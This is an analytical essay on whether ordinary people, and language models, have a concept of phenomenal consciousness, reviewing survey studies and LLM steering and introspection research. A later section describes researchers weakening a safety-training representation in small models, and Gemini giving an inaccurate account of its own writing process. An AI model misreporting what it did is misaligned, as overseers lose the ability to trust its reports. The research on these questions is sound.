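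She still has to decide what the feature represents. A feature that is active for cars, buses and bicycles could stand for vehicles, things with wheels or things found on roads. To choose, she has to check whether it is also active for sledges, rafts, office chairs and traffic lights, just as she would ask a person about them. If it is active for sledges and rafts but not for office chairs or traffic lights, "vehicle" is a reasonable name, because that is roughly how English speakers use the word.

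## What do surveys about minds show, in people and in models?

Being in pain feels a certain way, and so does seeing the red of a ripe tomato. Philosophers call this felt side of mental life phenomenal consciousness, and David Chalmers has described it as "the most central and manifest aspect of our mental lives". If it is that obvious, people who have never studied philosophy should have a concept of it (a "folk concept"). Some philosophers also treat its obviousness as a reason to believe that it exists, so the dispute over its existence is now partly about what ordinary people think.

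To find out whether people have the philosophers' concept of phenomenal consciousness, researchers ask about particular states, such as feeling pain or seeing red, and check whether people treat them as a group. Someone with the concept should separate these states from beliefs and intentions, which need not feel like anything. Researchers can't just ask whether a robot is phenomenally conscious, because hardly anybody would understand the question. Even "consciousness" is not an everyday word in the philosophers' sense. Reuter, in *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*, found it 21,011 times in the Corpus of Contemporary American English, but roughly 13,000 uses came from academic articles and scientific blogs, and many of the others meant being awake. In a large database of children's conversations, he found 4,348 uses of "hurt" but only one of "conscious" or a similar word, by a nine-year-old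 reading a story.

### Can a corporation feel regret?

Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz argued in 2008 that ordinary people have the concept of phenomenal consciousness. They had people rate sentences about the fictional Acme Corporation from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). Five sentences about states such as beliefs and intentions had average ratings between 5.2 and 6.6. Five about states that philosophers regard as felt, such as great joy and excruciating pain, had average ratings between 2.1 and 4.7.

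Another comparison seemed to isolate feeling. "Acme Corp. regrets its recent decision" scored 6.1, while "Acme Corp. is feeling regret" scored 2.8. Being upset scored 5.3, and feeling upset scored 1.9. Knobe and Prinz concluded that people think a company can regret something but can't feel anything, because it has the wrong physical make-up.

However, the sentences in these pairs differ in context as well as in the word "feeling". Only one includes what the company regrets ("its recent decision"). Adam Arico varied the two separately, using sentences about McDonald's and a man called Donald. Reuter reports that adding "feeling" had no effect on how natural the sentences sounded, whereas adding "about the court's ruling" had a large effect. The missing context therefore probably caused most of the gap that Knobe and Prinz found. Arico's participants still found it stranger to say that McDonald's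 was upset than that Donald was, but mainly when the sentence had no context.

In *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*, Sytsma and Machery object more broadly that companies behave differently from people, and that someone without the concept of phenomenal consciousness could notice this too. They asked 22 students to rate sentences about what Acme does. "Acme Corporation is suing GenCorp" scored 6.2, and "Acme Corporation is eating a burrito with hot sauce" scored 1.2. They measured the gap between the two kinds of mental state again, with 51 other students, and it was no larger than the gap between the two kinds of action. A company can't smile, laugh or eat, so people who associate joy with smiling and laughing would find "experiencing great joy" odd for the same reason they find the burrito sentence odd.

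Knobe and Prinz had tried to answer this in advance. They imagined a Microsoft whose finance department warns the other departments when money runs low, after which everyone stops work and reflects on past mistakes. They said this company would be in a state with much the same causes and effects as depression. Sytsma and Machery reply that people who read "Acme Corporation is getting depressed" are unlikely to imagine all this. Knobe and Prinz also asked people whether a chair that a sorceress had given a mind could feel happy or sad. The average answer was 5.6, compared with 1.8 for Acme. This shows that people will credit something with feelings even if it doesn't have a human body. But the chair makes requests and complains when they aren't met, so the result also fits the behavioural explanation.

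To rule that explanation out, a researcher has to compare things that behave in the same way.

### The robot that sees red

In an experiment published in 2010, Sytsma and Machery had participants read about either an ordinary person or Jimmy, a simple robot that doesn't look human, doing matching tasks. Some versions of the task involved telling colours apart, and others involved something that would hurt a person. Participants then rated whether Jimmy saw red or felt pain, on a scale from 1 ("clearly no") to 7 ("clearly yes"). People without philosophical training gave average ratings of 5.15 for seeing red and 2.54 for feeling pain. People with philosophical training tended to deny both, with an average of 3.48 for seeing red.

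Philosophers treat seeing red and feeling pain as standard examples of phenomenal consciousness. If ordinary people had the same concept and thought that a robot lacks phenomenal consciousness, they too should have denied both that it sees red and that it feels pain. Sytsma and Machery concluded that people generally don't have this concept. They suggested that people instead group states by whether they are pleasant or unpleasant, but Sytsma gave up that idea after further experiments. The contrast with the philosophers is also not very sharp, since the philosophers' 3.48 is only about half a point below the middle of the scale.

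The most common objection is that "see red" is ambiguous. It can mean having a visual experience of red, or just detecting that something is red, as a camera with the right software does. If ordinary people understood the question in the second way, their answers don't show whether they have a concept of experience. Sytsma tested this by also letting people answer that the robot had "detected" red, which anyone who meant only that should have chosen. The answers about seeing red stayed much the same. Sytsma and Ozdemir later asked whether the robot "experienced" red, and again found no significant difference.

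Other studies examined how people group a wider range of states. In 2007 Heather Gray and two colleagues had over 1,200 people compare pairs such as a frog and a fetus, and say which was more capable of states such as hunger, fear and planning. The answers formed two groups, which they called experience and agency, much like the philosophers' distinction. But when Kara Weisman and colleagues had each person rate a single being on many abilities, they found three groups, related to the body, social emotions, and perception and thought. Seeing was grouped with remembering and choosing, apart from pain and hunger. Reuter points out that the philosophers' distinction might predict three groups, because emotions are both felt and about something. The position of seeing is harder to explain this way. In several later studies, though, people put dreaming and vivid imagining closer to pain.

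The results for dreams suggest that people think about what seeing feels like when there is no object to attend to, and otherwise think about the tomato. If so, the robot study is good evidence that people don't automatically apply the philosophers' concept when they hear about seeing, but much weaker evidence that they lack it. The Polish article *Czy istnieje potoczne pojęcie świadomości fenomenalnej?* ("Is there a folk concept of phenomenal consciousness?") goes further, arguing that there are serious doubts about whether these studies measure what they are meant to, and that the question remains open.

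### Pain that nobody feels

Pain should be the easiest case for someone who believes in a folk concept. A chocolate bar can look different from how it really is, but on the standard philosophical view a pain can't. On that view, a person has a pain exactly when they feel one. Many philosophers think ordinary people assume this.

Kevin Reuter and Justin Sytsma tested the claim with a story about soldiers who are seriously injured in battle but behave normally and say that they feel no pain, then report severe pain once the battle is over. Participants had to choose whether an injured soldier had pain during the battle but didn't feel it, or had no pain. Most of them (70.2 per cent) chose the unfelt pain, and in nearly all the other studies by Reuter and Sytsma, roughly two thirds of participants rejected the standard view. In a related study, 65 per cent of people accepted that a woman who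 seemed to feel a pain in her ankle after taking an antidepressant might have hallucinated it. Reuter and Sytsma concluded that most people probably think of pain as something in the body, not as a conscious state of mind.

This would help to explain the robot study. If redness is in the tomato and pain is in the injured ankle, a metal robot with a camera has what it needs to see red but has no part that could feel pain.

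The critics mostly doubt that people have one simple concept of pain. Tim Salomons and colleagues found that people's answers depend heavily on context. Emma Borg and colleagues suggest that the concept has several strands, and Michelle Liu suggests that the word has more than one sense. On any of these views, the soldier story may lead people to think of pain as bodily, while a story about a headache leads them to think of it as mental. Reuter replies that the critics' results also count against the standard view as an account of what ordinary people think. That seems right, but the results also make it much less certain that most people have a bodily concept of pain.

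The available answers may also have influenced the result. In the story, soldiers deny feeling pain, but they could be wrong. A reader who thinks the soldier felt pain but was too busy fighting to notice or admit it has no suitable answer, and would probably choose unfelt pain because the only other answer is that he had no pain at all.

Even if most people believe in unfelt pain, they may still have a folk concept of consciousness. Anyone who says that the soldier had a pain he didn't feel is distinguishing the pain from the feeling of it. Reuter found the same distinction in a corpus. People tend to say that they "feel" a mild pain but "have" a strong one, much as they say that something "looks" red when they are less sure of its colour. The soldier study therefore counts against the philosophers' account of the word "pain", but it also suggests that people have some idea of the difference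 between how a state feels and what it is. The philosophers' concept is much more general, since it covers everything that feels like something.

### What people mean by "experience"

Philosophers usually think that if ordinary English has a word for the general concept, it is "experience". To check how people use the word, Sytsma and Fischer (2023), in *‘Experience’, ordinary and philosophical*, drew 100 random uses of "experience" and 100 of "experiences" from each of three sources: the non-academic part of the American corpus, its academic part, and ten leading philosophy journals. Both researchers independently sorted all the examples into categories based on dictionary definitions, and they agreed on the main category in 93 per cent of cases. The table shows how often the words were used as nouns for something mental.

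| Source | "experience" | "experiences" |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academic texts | 3% | 2% |
| Academic texts | 13% | 5% |
| Philosophy journals, all articles | 35% | 75% |
| Philosophy journals, articles on the mind | 66% | 86% |

Outside academic writing, 44 per cent of the uses of "experience" were about knowledge or skill, or how someone had acquired it, as in working for a couple of years "to get experience", and 41 per cent were about events that someone had taken part in, such as going to a small school. "Experiences" nearly always referred to events. Only five of the 195 non-academic examples used the noun for something mental, and all five came from contexts at least partly academic or religious, including an article by a Yale professor and a discussion of a central Sikh text.

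The study is strong evidence that this use is rare, but not that it doesn't exist. If 3 per cent of ordinary uses of "experience" were mental, a sample of 98 would still contain none of them about one time in 20, and the non-academic part of the corpus, which has about 160,000 uses, would contain about 4,800 of them. Sytsma and Fischer counted verbs separately, and one of their non-academic examples mentions the paranoia that white people "experience". They don't think this obviously refers to a felt state, but paranoia is surely a state of mind, so it is too strong to say that people outside universities never use the word for mental states.

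Chalmers defends philosophers' use of "experience" by pointing out that one can experience both disappointment and a concert. He thinks the word expresses a single notion of phenomenal consciousness in both uses, at least in his own dialect. Sytsma and Fischer answer that a concert is a public event and that going to one involves much more than seeing and hearing. They suspect that philosophers who already think in terms of inner states read them into ordinary phrases without noticing.

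Their result is also a problem for the robot study. Sytsma and Ozdemir had asked whether Jimmy "experienced" red because critics expected this word to bring out the phenomenal meaning. If ordinary speakers hardly ever use it that way, changing "see" to "experience" tested little, and people may have taken both questions to be about what the robot encountered. The version that offered "detected" as an alternative doesn't have this problem, so it answers the charge of ambiguity better.

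### Does a missing word mean a missing concept?

People can have a concept without a word for it, as English speakers do for the day after tomorrow. Sytsma and Fischer accept this, but they argue from their opponents' premise that phenomenal consciousness is so central to our lives that ordinary language must have a word for it. If "experience" is not that word, the opponents need another word or a different argument.

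Sytsma and Fischer looked for other candidate words using a program that was trained on two online encyclopaedias of philosophy and compares the contexts in which words appear. The familiar nouns closest to "experience" were "perception", "awareness" and "sensation". In ordinary English, "perception" and "awareness" are mostly about noticing or understanding things. "Sensation" comes closer, but people don't usually call seeing a tomato a sensation. Sytsma and Fischer conclude that the burden of proof is now on those who believe in a folk concept, but grant that people might have the concept without ever needing to talk about it.

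That possibility deserves more weight than they give it. Reuter notes that people prefer specific words to very general ones. In the American corpus, "dog" occurs 98,847 times and "living being" only 354 times, but Americans surely have a concept that covers both dogs and trees. Pain, joy and the look of a tomato are at least as varied as dogs and trees, and people rarely need to mention them all together in everyday life. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of finding no everyday word is 0.6 if people have the concept without discussing it, and 0.9 if they don't have it. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.5, so finding no word would raise an undecided person's confidence that the concept is missing from 50 to 60 per cent.

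Sytsma and Fischer also consider a more radical conclusion. If philosophers believe in phenomenal consciousness because it is supposed to be obvious to everyone, and it turns out not to be, perhaps it doesn't exist. They rightly don't think their study could justify this by itself. Finding that phenomenal consciousness isn't obvious to everyone would remove one reason for believing in it, but people can lack a concept of something they have, just as everyone had blood pressure before anyone had the concept of it.

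### Cows, cars and chatbots

In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) put similar questions to three small open language models from 2024, Llama 3 8B and two versions of Gemma 2. Most of the questions came from a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure how readily people see minds in other things. Examples include to what extent cows have intentions, the ocean has consciousness and a television set experiences emotions. Each model answered each question 100 times on a scale from 0 to 10. The comparison group was 500 Americans who had answered most of the same questions in 2023.

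The researchers then altered the models' internal representations and asked again. In one condition, they weakened a representation associated with safety training, the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. In the other, they strengthened a representation associated with a model's claims to be conscious. The table gives the average ratings.

| Rated thing | People | Standard models | Safety representation weakened | Consciousness representation strengthened |
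|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 6.25 | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 |
| Chatbots | 2.57 | 2.41 | 4.39 | 6.95 |
| Mountains, trees, the ocean and so on | 2.36 | 2.26 | 4.33 | 6.99 |
| Technology | 1.86 | 1.88 | 3.66 | 6.82 |
| The model itself | – | 2.17 | 4.77 | 7.04 |
| Humans | – | 7.00 | 7.57 | 7.11 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that safety training, by discouraging models from claiming to have minds, also makes them attribute less mind to animals than people do. The models' scores on tests of reasoning about people's minds did not change significantly in either condition. These tests use stories about people, with questions such as whether one character wanted to help another. The researchers infer that the training affects beliefs about which things have minds but not the ability to reason about minds.

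The figure of 4.04 for animals is an average across models that differ widely. Llama's average was 6.23, almost exactly the human figure, while the two Gemma models averaged 3.02 and 2.92. For technology, the models' combined average is close to the human 1.86 only because Llama's high rating of 4.84 offsets the Gemmas' 0.82 and 0.01. Llama attributed some degree of mind to almost everything, while the Gemmas attributed almost none to anything except humans and, to some extent, animals. Only the Gemmas' results therefore support the claim that standard models underrate animals.

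The ratings also cover much more than consciousness. The five questions about animals concern free will, intentions, emotions, having a mind of one's own, and consciousness, each for a different kind of animal. A model could give cows a high score for intentions without attributing any feelings to them. The average measures how much mind a model attributes to animals, and only indirectly how it applies the concept of phenomenal consciousness.

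### A changed concept or changed answers?

The low ratings may mean that training changed the models' concept of a mind, so that they now group a cheetah with things that have little or no emotion. Training may instead have left the concept mostly unchanged and altered only what the models are likely to say when someone asks about it directly, much as a person can learn at work never to discuss religion and still have the concept of a god.

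The unchanged test scores seem to favour the second reading, since a damaged concept of mind should make it harder to work out what a character wants. But the test stories are about people, and the models' ratings of humans hardly changed either. A model could still reason well about human minds while no longer counting animals as having minds.

Kim and colleagues also compared representations in the base and post-trained versions of Llama. In the post-trained version, the representation of seeing minds in things was more strongly opposed to the one associated with refusing harmful requests, while the representation involved in reasoning about other people's minds did not change significantly. The researchers found the representation of seeing minds in things by comparing sentences that affirm, for example, that robots are conscious with sentences that deny it. That representation could therefore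 reflect either a belief about robots or a readiness to say one thing rather than the other, and we would expect a change in either case. Llama was the only model they could examine this way, and it was the one that rated animals just as people do.

People rated animals 4.4 points above technology, while the standard models rated them 2.2 points above. The alterations reduced the models' gap to 1.9 points in the safety condition and 0.7 in the consciousness condition, where the models gave nearly everything about 7. If training had suppressed a human-like concept and the alterations had restored it, the gap should have grown. The alterations moved the models' ratings of animals closer to people's, but moved their ratings of chatbots, natural things and technology much further away.

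This looks more like a general shift towards fairly positive answers than the return of a concept. The models also became more inclined to say that ghosts, werewolves, the Loch Ness monster and crystal healing exist. This shift might also explain the result in the paper's title. The altered models came closer to people's answers on 95 questions about religion, happiness, hope and similar topics from a large American survey. On life after death, for example, the standard models scored −0.73 on a scale from −1 to 1, people scored 0.61, and the models in the consciousness condition scored 0.53. In the examples that Kim and colleagues give from this survey, people lean towards the positive answer, so a model that becomes more positive about everything will agree with them more about heaven, even though it agrees with them less about televisions.

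The pull towards high numbers can't be so strong that the altered models agree with anything, because they did as well as before on stories with right and wrong answers. It may affect only questions of opinion. Researchers could test for it by asking the models how far a cow *lacks* intentions, or how durable a car is. A general pull towards high numbers would raise both ratings. If the models had only become more willing to attribute minds to things, their rating for the cow's lack of intentions would fall and their rating for the car would stay the same.

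Distinguishing a changed concept from changed answers would also require tasks that don't ask about minds directly. A model could continue a story in which a driver has left a dog and a laptop in a hot car and has time to go back for only one. If the standard Gemma models have stopped sorting animals with things that can suffer, their continuations should show less concern for the dog than their altered versions' continuations do. If only their direct answers have changed, both sets of continuations should show about the same concern. On the present evidence, changed answers are the more likely explanation, because the alterations changed the ratings a lot without making the models' sorting more like people's.

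### "I am conscious" as usage and as testimony

The standard models rated themselves 2.17 on average for having a mind, and those in the consciousness condition rated themselves 7.04. Much of this increase resulted from the study's method, because the researchers chose the strength of the alteration partly by how far it raised such self-ratings. The increases for animals and oceans are more interesting because they were not selected for in this way.

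When a person says "I'm in pain", the sentence is evidence of how she uses the word "pain", and it is also testimony that she is in pain. A survey of what people say about robots uses only the first kind of evidence. With a model, it is easy to mistake the first kind for the second and treat a high self-rating as a sign that the model is conscious.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose that a model's report about itself counts as introspection when it accurately describes an internal state or process of the model and that state or process helped cause the report. They deliberately leave out the traditional idea that introspection gives direct access that nobody else could have.

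In the first example, Google's Gemini wrote a short poem about elephants and then described its writing process, which it said included reading the poem aloud several times. It had no means of doing this. People often describe their writing this way, and Comșa and Shanahan think Gemini's report imitates such descriptions and was not caused by the process that produced the poem, so it fails the test.

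They then had Gemini write a sentence about elephants and judge from it whether its temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, was high or low. At a low temperature, the model wrote a plain fact about the size of elephants and answered that the setting was low. At a high temperature, it wrote a florid sentence about stampeding hordes and answered that the setting was high. The temperature affected the sentence, and the sentence affected the answer, so these reports pass their test. The model was not always right, and they offer the case as an illustration and did not measure how often it succeeds. Anyone else who read the sentence could have drawn the same conclusion, so the model has no special access to its temperature. Passing the test shows that a report carries information about the model but does not show that the model feels anything, and Comșa and Shanahan presume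 that no conscious experience accompanies the report.

A model's claim to be conscious is harder to test than its answer about its temperature setting. The researcher chose the temperature and can check the answer against it, but nobody has an independent way to check whether a model is conscious. The experiment by Kim and colleagues shows that a representation inside the model influences the claim. But they identified that representation from examples of text that claims or denies consciousness, so it may simply encode which of the two to say. They state that they are not asking whether models are conscious.

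The altered models' other ratings are a further reason not to treat their self-ratings as testimony. The same alteration raised the models' average rating for having a soul from 2.35 to 7.43, and it raised the rating for technology, a group of questions that includes cars and television sets, to 6.82. Anyone who accepts these models' claims to be conscious needs a reason to reject their claims about television sets. The self-ratings also stayed very close to the ratings for chatbots in every condition, so the models may be basing their self-ratings on what they would say about chatbots in general, without observing themselves.

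A standard model's denial that it is conscious is no better as evidence. Kim and colleagues say a central aim of developers is to prevent models from claiming consciousness, partly because such claims can reinforce some users' delusions. The larger Gemma model rated itself 0.00 on average for being conscious. Successful training would produce that answer whether or not the model was conscious, so the answer is almost no evidence either way.

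The same answers may still be informative as examples of how a model uses a concept. A researcher could describe some invented creatures to a model, mention that certain of them feel nothing, and ask which ones an anaesthetic would help and which ones it would be cruel to injure. If the model consistently drew the right conclusions, and irrelevant details of the creatures made no difference, this would be evidence that it has some concept of consciousness, but not that it is conscious. A person born unable to feel pain can learn which injuries hurt other people and why they take painkillers, and this knowledge is at least a large part of the concept of pain. A newborn baby can presumably be in pain without having any concept of it.
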